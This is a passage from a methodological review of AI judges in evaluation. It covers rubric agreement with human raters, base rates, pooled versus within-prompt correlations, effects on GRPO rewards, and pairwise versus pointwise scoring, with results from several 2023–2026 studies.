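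*FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison, because it measures agreement between individuals. It used three AI judges and three experts with about ten years' experience each in securities research. The average kappa was 0.694 between a judge and an expert and 0.622 between two experts, so on these items the judges agreed with the experts somewhat better than the experts agreed with each other.

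Allowing partial credit can lower agreement. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) measured agreement by macro F1, which averages an accuracy-like score for each verdict so that rare verdicts count as much as common ones. Macro F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 when the only verdicts were "met" and "unmet", and 0.53 to 0.57 when a middle verdict was available. Some of that drop occurs because a third verdict makes it harder to agree by chance. When verdicts are equally common, random guessing scores about 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three.

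### Why agreement needs the base rate

A raw agreement rate means little unless you know how often people mark a criterion as met. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a response and a criterion. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time, and all the physicians on a case agreed 77.5% of the time. A judge that marked every criterion as met would therefore match a physician about as often as physicians matched one another. Two physicians marking criteria at random with this pass rate would agree 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 65% of the time, so the physicians' actual agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.37.

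The share of flawed responses in a test set can also make a bad rubric look better than a good one. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, one machine-written rubric separated good responses from flawed ones no better than chance. It failed nearly every response, so its accuracy was higher than a hand-written rubric's whenever more than 80% of the test set was flawed. Reporting both the share of human-accepted responses that the judge accepts and the share of human-rejected responses that it rejects is safer.

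Easy criteria raise agreement for the same reason. Luan and colleagues had models write 14,450 criteria and kept the 3,687 on which three judges agreed for every report. Every report met 1,056 of these, and no report met 31. Dropping both groups left the ranking of ten products unchanged but widened the gap between the best and worst from 25.6 to 36.4 percentage points.

### What physicians disagree about

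Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of the disagreement in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance in verdicts to the physician, 15.8% to the criterion, and 81.8% to the case. Removing the verdicts of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between responses that physicians agreed about. Two physicians judging the same case disagreed about 22% of the time. For yes/no verdicts, the variance within cases is half that rate, 0.11, and the total variance is 0.77 × 0.23 ≈ 0.18. Disagreement therefore makes up roughly 60% of the variance, which is still a lot for criteria meant to be easy to check.

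Some of the disagreement among physicians is avoidable. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased as when there was no uncertainty. When the medicine was uncertain, the odds were about the same as with no uncertainty (a ratio of 1.01). This suggests that giving physicians fuller cases would reduce disagreement, but only somewhat, because missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained just 3% of the variance in disagreement.

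### From criterion errors to score errors

A judge that is right on 90% of criteria can still give poor totals. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each. Let a be the chance that the judge awards an undeserved point on a criterion, and b the chance that it withholds a deserved one. If errors on different criteria are independent, the error in the total has

$$\text{mean} = 10\,(a-b), \qquad \text{variance} = 10\,\big[(a+b)-(a-b)^2\big]$$

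If a 10% error rate is split evenly between undeserved points and missed points, a and b are both 0.05. The mean error in the total is then 0, and the standard deviation is 1 point. If every error is an undeserved point, a is 0.10 and b is 0. The total is then 1 point too high on average, and the standard deviation falls only to 0.95.

When a benchmark averages scores over 100 responses, the balanced errors shrink to about 0.1 points, but the one-sided errors still add a full point. Increasing the number of criteria to 40 reduces the standard deviation of the balanced errors from 10% of the total to 5%, but the one-sided errors still add 10%.

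One-sided errors can also shrink the differences between scores, because a judge that wrongly credits unmet criteria adds more points to responses that miss more of them. If it credits a third of unmet criteria, a response that meets four of ten gets 6 on average and one that meets seven gets 8, so a three-point difference shrinks to two.

Errors are often not independent, because a judge that misreads a response may get several related criteria wrong. If errors on different criteria have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the balanced errors is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as it would be with independent errors, and the standard deviation is 1.7 points instead of 1. Unequal weights also add noise. In the ibuprofen rubric, a 10% rate of balanced errors gives a standard deviation of 2.0 points out of 10, compared with 1.6 for four equal weights, because so much depends on one verdict.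 An author who gives one criterion most of the weight should therefore word it with particular care and test it.

Adding more judges may not correct these errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that when Jev, the commercial judge, was confidently wrong about a criterion, 96% of the verdicts from three language models repeated its mistake. The rate would have been about 50% if the errors were independent.

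### Clearer criteria and agreement with people

It seems reasonable to look for criteria on which judges disagree and rewrite them more clearly. In October 2026, Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether this also brings judges closer to people. They used news summaries from SummEval, medical conversations from HealthBench, and dialogue replies from a data set called USR, and worked in four steps:

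1. A model split each rubric into separate criteria, 75 in total.
2. Five judges from three companies marked the criteria on a fifth of the data.
3. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the criteria with the most disagreement, 23 in all, without seeing any human scores.
4. The judges scored the rest of the data with the old and new rubrics, and with a control version in which the same model had rewritten 23 other criteria.

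For the summaries and replies, the judges in the last step scored each quality, such as coherence, instead of adding up the criteria. The table compares the new rubrics with the old ones and gives 95% intervals. Krippendorff's α measures agreement among judges, and the measure of agreement with people varies by data set.

| Data | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
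|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Only the first change was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The control edits had almost no effect on agreement among judges of the summaries, so it mattered which criteria the model rewrote.

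Han and Kim's explanation is that the model had no information about how the human raters had read an unclear criterion. If it chose a different reading, the judges would converge on the wrong one. They suggest using disagreement between judges to find unclear criteria, then using a few human scores or the raters' original instructions to settle what those criteria mean.

There is also a statistical reason to expect little change. Han and Kim compared people's scores with the average of all five judges, and averaging had already removed most of the differences between judges. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an increase in α from 0.577 to 0.646 raises the reliability of a five-judge average only from 0.87 to 0.90. Even if the new wording had removed nothing but noise, agreement with people would have risen by less than 0.01, which this experiment could not have detected. The result shows that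 agreement among judges is a poor substitute for checking against people, but it does not show that clearer criteria are useless. However, agreement with people was slightly higher with the control edits than with the targeted edits on all three data sets, which gives some reason for concern, although none of these differences was statistically significant.

*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) reports a much larger gap between consensus and accuracy. Four judges' rubric scores had an average correlation of 0.93 with one another but correlated only modestly with whether the AI agent got the right answer.

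Han and Kim also found a wording problem that is easy to avoid. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response does *not* ask follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response consisting of follow-up questions failed, then marked the criterion as met. A second judge gave the same wrong verdict. Where possible, criteria should be worded so that "yes" means the response did something good.

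### Whether a sum misses overall quality

A response can meet every criterion and still be badly organized or unpersuasive. It also gets no credit for strengths the rubric's author didn't foresee. *SoK* (2026), a survey on grading legal answers, adds that rubrics don't catch every fundamental error.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for this objection in *JudgmentBench*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality by asking for more or less depth, precision, nuance and so on. Practicing lawyers scored some responses with expert-written rubrics and chose between others on overall quality. The response meant to be better got the higher rubric total only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance is 50%. It won 66.9% of the overall comparisons.

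The totals failed mainly because the criteria rarely distinguished between levels. In about three-quarters of single-criterion comparisons, responses from two levels got the same points. Removing deductions made little difference to the lawyers' results, so deductions did not cause the failure. The rubric scores were also noisy, with a reliability of 0.442 across the 206 cases where several lawyers scored the same response.

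But the lawyers' overall choices are an imperfect measure of quality, because the response meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. When the researchers replaced the weaker response with one longer than the excellent response, the lawyers chose the excellent response 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. The lawyers noticed something that the rubrics didn't measure, and some of it may have been length.

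Few studies compare rubric totals directly with overall human ratings. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) does so for AI-written research ideas, experiment plans and papers. Three people rated how closely each one matched a human original, from 0 to 4, and an AI judge marked a checklist. The checklist totals had Spearman correlations of 0.64 to 0.70 with the average human rating, compared with 0.50 to 0.64 for AI judges that gave one overall grade.

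This favors separate criteria, but only weakly. The sample had 20 examples, so the interval around 0.70 runs from about 0.37 to 0.87. Si and colleagues also chose the weights that gave the highest correlation with human ratings, and report that equal weights did worse. Unless they tuned the weights on other examples, which they don't mention doing, some of the advantage is probably luck.

The total score from a set of criteria can track a single quality well. *AutoChecklist* (2026) scored 100 news summaries by converting the share of criteria each one met to a 1–5 scale. The correlation with expert ratings was 0.835 for consistency with the article and 0.819 for fluency, using the better of two checklists for each quality. Both qualities are narrower than overall quality, so a checklist can cover more of what they involve.

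Even an imperfect total has uses that an overall impression doesn't. *SoK* points out that a bare preference gives a student no reasons or feedback. Someone who relies on totals can test them by asking people to grade a sample of responses overall, then reading the responses where the total and the grade differ most. If people consistently dislike responses with high totals, the rubric probably lacks a criterion or gives one too little weight.

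## Agreement across prompts and agreement within one prompt

Researchers usually calculate a judge's correlation with people from a pool of responses to many prompts. A high value can reflect two different abilities. The judge may recognize which prompts drew good answers in general, or it may recognize the better answer to a single prompt. Four responses are enough to separate the two:

| | Prompt A, first answer | Prompt A, second answer | Prompt B, first answer | Prompt B, second answer |
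|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Judge | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.8, and the judge's scores are never more than a point away from the human's. Yet for both prompts the judge gives the higher score to the worse answer, so an application that used it to choose answers would do better by choosing at random.

### Splitting the correlation in two

Every score is the average for its prompt plus a deviation from that average. The human's 4 for prompt A, for example, is 4.5 − 0.5. Let B be the share of a rater's variance that lies between prompt averages and W = 1 − B the share that lies within prompts. If every prompt has the same number of responses, then

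$$r_{\text{pooled}} = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B_h B_j} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{W_h W_j}$$

The between-prompt correlation, r_between, is the correlation between the two raters' prompt averages. The within-prompt correlation, r_within, is Pearson's r between their deviations from those averages. In the example, both raters average 4.5 on prompt A and 1.5 on prompt B, so r_between is 1. Their deviations are opposites, so r_within is −1. Since 90% of each rater's variance lies between prompts, the pooled correlation is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

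In an extreme case from machine translation, researchers tested their statistics with "sentinel" scorers that are given only part of the material. One sentinel is given only the sentence to be translated, so it has to give every translation of that sentence the same score and can't tell a good one from a bad one. Its pooled correlation with human scores can still be positive, because difficult sentences tend to get worse translations. According to *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024), work with sentinels showed that pooling can make comparisons between scorers unfair.

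The usual alternative in translation, which Deutsch and colleagues call "group-by-item", is to average the correlations for each source sentence. This differs slightly from r_within because it counts every prompt equally, while r_within gives more weight to prompts whose answers differ a lot. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) correlates the differences between translations of the same sentence, which gives r_within if each pair is counted in both orders. The choice of method changed the rank of another sentinel, which is given the translation but not the original and so can't check accuracy. On English–German data, it ranked 10th among the scorers by pooled correlation, 11th by the average of per-sentence correlations and 16th by the correlation of differences.

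### A judge choosing among four answers

Landesberg's study measured both kinds of agreement on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, each with four candidate answers. The judge, which Landesberg identifies as GPT-5, gave each answer a whole number from 0 to 100 without an explanation. Its scores had a pooled correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores and a within-prompt correlation of 0.27.

Since 74% of the judge's variance and 81% of the reference's lay between prompts, the formula implies that the prompt averages correlated at about 0.53:

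$$0.47 \approx 0.53 \times 0.77 + 0.27 \times 0.22 = 0.41 + 0.06$$

So the judge's ability to tell apart answers to the same prompt added only 0.06 to its pooled correlation, which would have been 0.41 without it. If the judge had agreed perfectly with people within each prompt and its prompt averages had stayed the same, the pooled correlation would have been only 0.63.

Choosing the answer the judge scored highest achieved 21% of the possible gain over choosing at random (95% interval 18.8% to 23.2%). If scores followed a bell curve and never tied, this share would equal r_within, or 27%, because an answer the judge scored one standard deviation above the others would be, on average, r_within standard deviations better. Landesberg attributes the shortfall partly to ties. The judge used about 20 distinct values and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs.

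The bunching of the judge's scores at certain values is a more likely cause than the number of values, though Landesberg calls the 20 values a meaningful bottleneck. If the judge had used all 20 equally often, two unrelated scores would tie only 5% of the time. In Landesberg's simulation, cutting a continuous scale to 20 values lowered the share of the gain only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while cutting it to five lowered it to 40.8%.

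Breaking the ties didn't help much either. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score on 99% of them. Averaging five runs per answer cut that to 29%, but the judge's accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rerunning only the top two answers, and only when their scores were close, gave most of this improvement with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 prompts:

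| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The within-prompt correlation was lower than the pooled correlation for every judge. But ranking the five judges by pooled correlation gave the same order as ranking them by their share of the gain, so the pooled correlation would have been a reasonable way to decide which judge to use, though it was a poor predictor of how good that judge's choices would be.

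The gap between the pooled and within-prompt correlations should shrink when less of the variance lies between prompts, and a test on 512 mathematics problems supports this. The test used the correctness of each answer as the reference, and only 30% of the variance in correctness lay between problems. The pooled correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30.

### Where the reference scores came from

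The reference scores in this study were stored scores from an earlier pipeline, not human votes from Chatbot Arena. The pipeline is apparently the one that Landesberg and Narayan (2025) describe in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. That project took prompts from Chatbot Arena and generated new answers with five configurations of Llama models, one of them deliberately unhelpful. Arena's users never saw these answers, so they could not have voted on them. GPT-5 supplied the reference scores, as Sood (2026) also reports in *From Scores to Signs*, which reanalyzed a public sample from the project.

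The correlations of 0.47 and 0.27 therefore measure agreement between two sets of AI scores. The decomposition works with any reference, but human scores could give quite different values. Landesberg's closest test against people is probably the one on 300 prompts from HelpSteer2, a collection of human-rated responses. With two answers per prompt, the within-prompt correlation was 0.62 and the judge captured 49.5% of the possible gain.

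Noise in the reference scores also lowers the within-prompt correlation more than the pooled one. GPT-5 scored each answer once, at a temperature that allows random variation. If noise made up 5% of the variance in the reference scores, it would make up over a quarter of the 19% that lies within prompts. A perfect judge's within-prompt correlation would then be at most about 0.86, while its pooled correlation could reach 0.97.

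It is also unclear which model was the judge in the main study. In the earlier project, GPT-5 was the reference and GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model, was the judge. When Landesberg compared GPT-4.1-nano with GPT-5.2 in a separate test, the correlations were 0.49 pooled and 0.29 within prompts, almost the same as in the main study. GPT-5, by contrast, captured 80% of the possible gain in a test on 40 prompts. The judge in the main study may therefore have been GPT-4.1-nano, in which case the results provide little evidence about stronger judges.

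### Comparing the answers directly

Landesberg also tested whether the judge could tell answers apart better by seeing them together. It judged 7,000 pairs both ways, with these results:

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy, counting a tie as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |

Landesberg also reports that the share of the possible gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. These figures equal twice the accuracy minus one, so they are the same result on another scale.

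Some of the pairs were easy controls, in which one answer came from the unhelpful configuration. Separate scores ordered 98.2% of these correctly, compared with 67.6% of the ordinary pairs that didn't tie. Adding the unhelpful answers to the main study would have raised its pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the gain from 21.0% to 67.2%, without any change in the judge.

The published rates for the matched test are consistent with about 11% of the pairs being controls. If so, leaving out the controls would lower accuracy to about 56% for separate scores and 78% for direct comparisons. The controls inflate the accuracy of both methods, but they don't account for the difference between the methods.

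Easy pairs matter more in Sood's reanalysis, which concludes that the judge is better at ordering answers than at measuring them. The judge was right in 22 of the 26 pairs of answers to the same prompt that it didn't tie. It got all 18 pairs that contained an unhelpful answer right, but only four of the other eight, which is what guessing would achieve. Sood also reports 73.6% accuracy on a much larger set of untied pairs. Those pairs compare one configuration's answers to different prompts, so the figure measures agreement across prompts and can't show whether the judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt.

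Direct comparison was less successful when the judge had to choose among four answers. In an exploratory test, it raised the share of the possible gain from 20.7% to 51.3%, but hardly any prompts had all six comparisons. When Landesberg ran all six, separate scores did better:

| Judge | Prompts | Separate scores | All six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

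The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text that determine the cost). These samples are too small to establish that separate scores are better, but they show that a large improvement on pairs doesn't guarantee one on sets of four. Testing whether comparison generally agrees better with people would require human judgments as the reference.

### When pooled agreement is the right measure

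Pooled agreement is appropriate when a score has to mean the same thing for every prompt, such as when a company applies a pass mark, sends weak answers to a human reviewer, or looks for topics on which its chatbot does badly. The judge in the four-response example would be useful for all three. It prefers the worse answer to prompt B but correctly gives both answers low scores.

Ranking models calls for a third measure, agreement on each model's average score. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) argues that whether a statistic counts as system-level should depend on its meaning and intended use, even if it is calculated from individual scores. GPT-4.1-nano did well at ranking by averages in Landesberg and Narayan's experiments, where its raw scores put 90.9% of pairs of configurations in the same order as GPT-5's, averaged over several sample sizes. Four of the ten pairs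 included the unhelpful configuration. If GPT-4.1-nano always matched GPT-5 on those four, it matched on about 85% of the other six.

A higher pooled correlation may not improve individual choices. When Landesberg calibrated the five judges with a monotone curve, their pooled correlations rose by about 23% on average, but their share of the possible gain fell by 0.3 percentage points. When the calibration also used answer length, the pooled correlation rose by 38% and the share of the gain by 2.6 points, but the share of pairs the judges ordered correctly fell by 3.7 points.

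Anyone who plans to use a judge to choose between answers therefore needs human scores for at least two answers to each prompt, because within-prompt agreement can't be measured with only one. The answers should also be as similar in quality as those the judge will score in use. In a pilot with four answers from the same model to each of 24 prompts, the pooled correlation was 0.70, but choosing with the judge achieved only 2.2% of the possible gain. That is too few prompts for a reliable estimate, but it shows that the two measures can differ widely.

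### Training on differences between answers

Some training methods use only the differences within a prompt. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt and a judge or program gives each one a reward R. As *SCOPE-RL* (2026) sets out, training then strengthens or weakens each answer according to its advantage:

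$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

The mean and standard deviation come from the judge's scores for the answers to a single prompt. Subtracting the mean removes the judge's severity and the prompt's effect on the scores, and dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in how widely the judge spreads its scores. Recognizing that one prompt drew better answers than another can raise a judge's pooled correlation, but it doesn't affect the normalized scores. A high pooled correlation is therefore weak evidence that the judge's scores will make good rewards.

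Ties also hinder training directly. *BV-Blend* (2026) proves that if all the answers to a prompt receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), only 21 of 6,000 answers passed under a pass/fail reward, and even answers that met about 90% of the rubric got zero. With six answers per prompt, the model could have learned from at most 21 of the 1,000 groups. Partial-credit rewards were above zero for 62.2% of answers and differed among the answers to most prompts.

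Those differences help only if they are accurate. GRPO can turn a trivial difference into a large advantage because it divides by the standard deviation. If a judge gives four answers 85, 85, 85 and 84, their advantages are about 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. The advantages would be the same if the last score were 5. A judge that breaks ties at random would produce strong training signals that don't reflect the quality of the answers.

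Landesberg didn't train any models, so the effect of weak within-prompt agreement on training is an inference from the formula. Random errors should partly cancel over many prompts, so they would slow learning, but the model could still improve. If the judge consistently prefers something people don't, such as longer answers, those errors would not cancel, and the model would learn the judge's preference.

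## Whether pairwise comparison agrees better with people

Many researchers believe that AI judges agree with people better when they compare two responses than when they score each one. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), for example, argue in *Aligning with Human Judgement* that models' standards are closer to people's in comparisons than in ratings. Results from the two formats are hard to compare because studies of absolute scores usually report correlations, often around 0.5, while studies of comparisons report accuracy, often above 80%.

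### Converting correlations to accuracy

Suppose the scores of the judge and the people both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r. If the judge picks the response with the higher score in each pair, it picks the one people prefer with probability

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an accuracy of 67%, and an accuracy of 85% requires a correlation of about 0.89. When both responses answer the same prompt, the relevant correlation is the one within prompts, which is usually lower than the correlation pooled across prompts.

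The formula assumes that the test includes every pair, even those with hardly any difference in quality. Many benchmarks leave out the close pairs, which raises accuracy without any change in the judge. Under the same model:

| Correlation | Accuracy, all pairs | Clearest half of pairs | Clearest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| 0.50 | 67% | 76% | 82% |
| 0.70 | 75% | 87% | 93% |
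| 0.89 | 85% | 98% | over 99% |

So on the clearest half of pairs, a correlation of about 0.67 is enough for 85% accuracy.

Studies often leave out ties or pairs on which people disagreed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which popularized AI judges, found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4's single-answer scores also matched people's preferences well. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used only the 1,132 of 1,814 MT-Bench pairs on which the human raters were unanimous.

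The treatment of tied scores matters just as much. *PersEvalBench* (2026) has 403 pairs of chatbot responses, one of which uses the user's history appropriately while the other contains a deliberate error. When five judges scored each response from 1 to 5, they gave the better one a higher score in 63.0% of pairs and tied 35.9%, so they got only about 1% the wrong way round. Comparing the responses directly gave an accuracy of 89.0%. The result depends on how ties count:

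| Tied scores count as | Accuracy of scores | Accuracy of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 63% | 89% |
| Half right | 81% | 89% |
| Omitted | 98% | 89% |

Counting a tie as half right is the fairest default, because a user who has to choose can toss a coin and be right half the time. Leaving ties out of only one format makes that format look better by removing its hardest pairs. With half credit, pairwise comparison still leads by 8 percentage points here, although the correct answers come from how the researchers built the pairs rather than from human votes.

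### What a comparison cancels

Pairwise comparison removes severity and prompt effects, which is one argument for using it, but subtracting a judge's absolute scores for two answers to the same prompt removes them too. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of AI caregivers, derived a judge's preference between two responses from the difference between the judge's average scores for caregiving quality. Across 400 pairs with three human votes each, this preference matched the human majority 81.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64.

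Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores would probably fluctuate more than comparisons if the judge model changed. Sunkavalli's audit later found large shifts of this kind, but a change in how harshly a judge scores doesn't affect which of two responses scores higher.

There is also some evidence that judges and people don't disagree mainly because they use the scale differently. Liu and colleagues adjusted a judge's score probabilities to make it use each score about as often as people did. The average error for coherence fell from 1.62 to 1.16 points on a set of stories, but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on news summaries. If pairwise comparison does agree better with people, the reason is probably something other than how severely the judge scores.

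Comparison can also make judges favor whichever response comes first or second, an error that can't occur when responses are scored separately. Zheng and colleagues gave judges two similar answers from GPT-3.5 in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time and Claude v1 only 24%. A common remedy is to run both orders and declare a tie if the verdicts conflict, but this doubles the number of calls and brings back some of the ties that comparison was meant to avoid. In *PersEvalBench*, judges chose the same response in both orders 90.5% of the time, so the problem is probably smaller now, though Zheng and colleagues' pairs were unusually similar.

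### Breaking ties by averaging scores

The case for comparison is better where ties are concerned. Whole-number scores often tie, and judges rarely declare a tie when they compare. (Instructions contribute to this, as in Landesberg's matched test, where the comparison prompt told the judge to choose unless the responses were truly indistinguishable.)

However, most ties result from how researchers read the score. A language model assigns a probability to each possible score, and the usual practice is to keep only the likeliest one. Score averaging uses all of them:

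$$\bar{s} = \sum_k k \, P(\text{score}=k)$$

Suppose a judge gives one answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and another answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6.

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested this with four judges that scored responses from 1 to 9, and counted ties as half right. They used MT-Bench and RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs of responses in which the preferred one is known. For the scores in the table, the judges did not write an explanation first. The comparison columns average each judge's probabilities over both orders of the responses and show the better result of two prompts, one with an explanation and one without, which gives comparison a slight advantage.

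| Judge | RewardBench, likeliest score | RewardBench, average score | RewardBench, comparison | MT-Bench, likeliest score | MT-Bench, average score | MT-Bench, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 90.5% | 80.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 71.9% | 81.5% | 80.0% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 73.5% | 81.6% | 75.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 66.2% | 74.0% | 73.5% |

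For GPT-4o, averaging narrows the gap between scoring and comparison on RewardBench from 6.5 points to 2.5. Nearly all of the improvement comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's likeliest scores tied on 17% of pairs, and in 72% of those the average was higher for the right response. A tie already earns half credit, so breaking these ties should add 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 points, compared with the actual gain of 4.0.

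A finer scale is a poor substitute for averaging. When Wang, Zhang and Choi replaced the 9-point scale with a 99-point one, the share of pairs in which GPT-4o's most likely scores tied rose from 17% to 20%, while Llama's share fell from 35% to 24%. This fits the earlier evidence that judges favor a few round numbers, however many numbers the scale has.

Asking for an explanation first can make averaging over score probabilities less useful, because a judge that has written out its reasoning usually puts nearly all the probability on one score. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities was 10% of the scale without an explanation and 4% with one. Averaging also requires access to the probabilities, which some providers don't offer. Users can approximate the average by running the judge many times, but a judge that returns the same score on every run will still produce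 ties.

The three smaller judges did better with averaged scores than with comparisons on both benchmarks. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that a judge must be fairly capable to make use of two responses at once. But the problem may be asking only which response is better. When the small judges saw both responses and scored each one, they did much better on MT-Bench, where Mistral reached 80.4% and Llama 82.3%. On RewardBench, scoring the responses separately still worked slightly better.

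### Seeing small differences

The most convincing argument for pairwise comparison is that a judge can spot problems by seeing two responses together that it might miss when reading one alone. In the leap-year example, a judge that reads only the flawed answer may not think of the 400-year exception, but the omission is easy to notice if the other answer includes it.

The RewardBench results are consistent with this. For GPT-4o without explanations, comparison beat averaged scores by 5.6 points on reasoning problems (93.6% vs. 88.0%) and by 4.0 points on ordinary chat, but it made almost no difference on the hardest chat pairs (79.4% vs. 79.8%). When two solutions to a problem reach different answers, at least one must be wrong, so showing a judge both can prompt it to look for the mistake.

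*PersEvalBench* provides a rough estimate of how often comparison is right on pairs that received tied scores. If comparison did as well as scoring on the untied pairs, it was right on (89.0 − 63.0)/35.9 = 72% of the tied ones. Guessing would get about 50%, so the judges could detect differences that their scores didn't show.

Liu and colleagues found that pairwise comparison did better even when human ratings were the reference. Their method, PairS, sorts responses by merging short ranked lists, comparing the best remaining response from each list at every step. When the judge's probabilities show uncertainty, PairS keeps both orders as candidates and later picks the ranking that best fits all the verdicts. For 16 responses, simple sorting needs at most 49 comparisons, while comparing every pair needs 120. Keeping extra candidates requires more comparisons than simple sorting.

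They tested four judges on summaries and stories. The table averages the published Spearman correlations with human ratings over 11 combinations of data set and quality, such as the coherence of stories:

| Judge | Whole-number scores | Averaged scores | PairS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

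Averaging barely helped GPT-4 Turbo here, so ties don't explain the advantage of PairS. Some of it might come from the number of judgments, because each response gets only one score but takes part in several comparisons, whose errors partly cancel.

How much pairwise comparison helped also depended on the material. The two 7-billion-parameter judges gained most on news summaries and little or nothing on stories. But for the factual consistency of summaries in SummEval, switching to pairwise comparison lowered Mistral's correlation with people's scores from 0.37 to 0.30 and GPT-3.5's from 0.49 to 0.45. People had given 86.7% of those summaries a 5 for consistency, so in most comparisons the judge had to pick a winner between two summaries that people had scored the same.

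### Magnifying irrelevant differences

Side-by-side reading can also draw attention to differences that shouldn't count. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this on MT-Bench with four open judges from the Llama and Qwen families:

1. They recorded which of two responses each judge preferred, by comparison and by score.
2. They had a model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts.
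3. They judged the pair again and counted how often the rewritten response now won.

On average, the rewriting flipped 35% of the comparisons but only 9% of the preferences derived from scores. The rates were similar for all three styles, and the large judges did no better than the small ones overall.

This could also distort rankings. When Tripathi and colleagues made the responses of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose considerably in a ranking based on pairwise comparisons but less in one based on scores.

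However, the scores might be stable only because the judges ignore small differences of every kind, not just differences in style. Tripathi and colleagues also gave the judges pairs of responses in which both followed a set of formatting instructions perfectly. Scoring produced ties on 85% to 93% of these pairs, while pairwise comparison produced ties on only 2% to 7%. A tie was the right answer, so scoring was more accurate. But a judge that gives nearly everything the same score would also get these pairs right, and its preferences would rarely flip.

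How flips are counted adds to the problem. Suppose a judge perceives two answers as worth 4.3 and 4.0, and a more confident tone adds 0.4 to the second. A comparison would flip, but both scores would still round to 4. The tone would influence the judge equally in both formats but change only the comparison's result. Tripathi and colleagues averaged over score probabilities, which normally breaks ties, but the high tie rates suggest that the judges put almost all the probability on one score or that the averages were rounded.

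A further experiment shows that insensitivity isn't the whole explanation. In each pair, one response followed three formatting instructions and the other broke at least one. Judges could usually identify the better response with either scoring or comparison. When the worse response also sounded assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of scores hardly changed. The scores therefore reflected the broken instructions and were little affected by tone. But a simple program can detect a broken formatting rule, so the result may not extend to subtler faults such as a weak argument.

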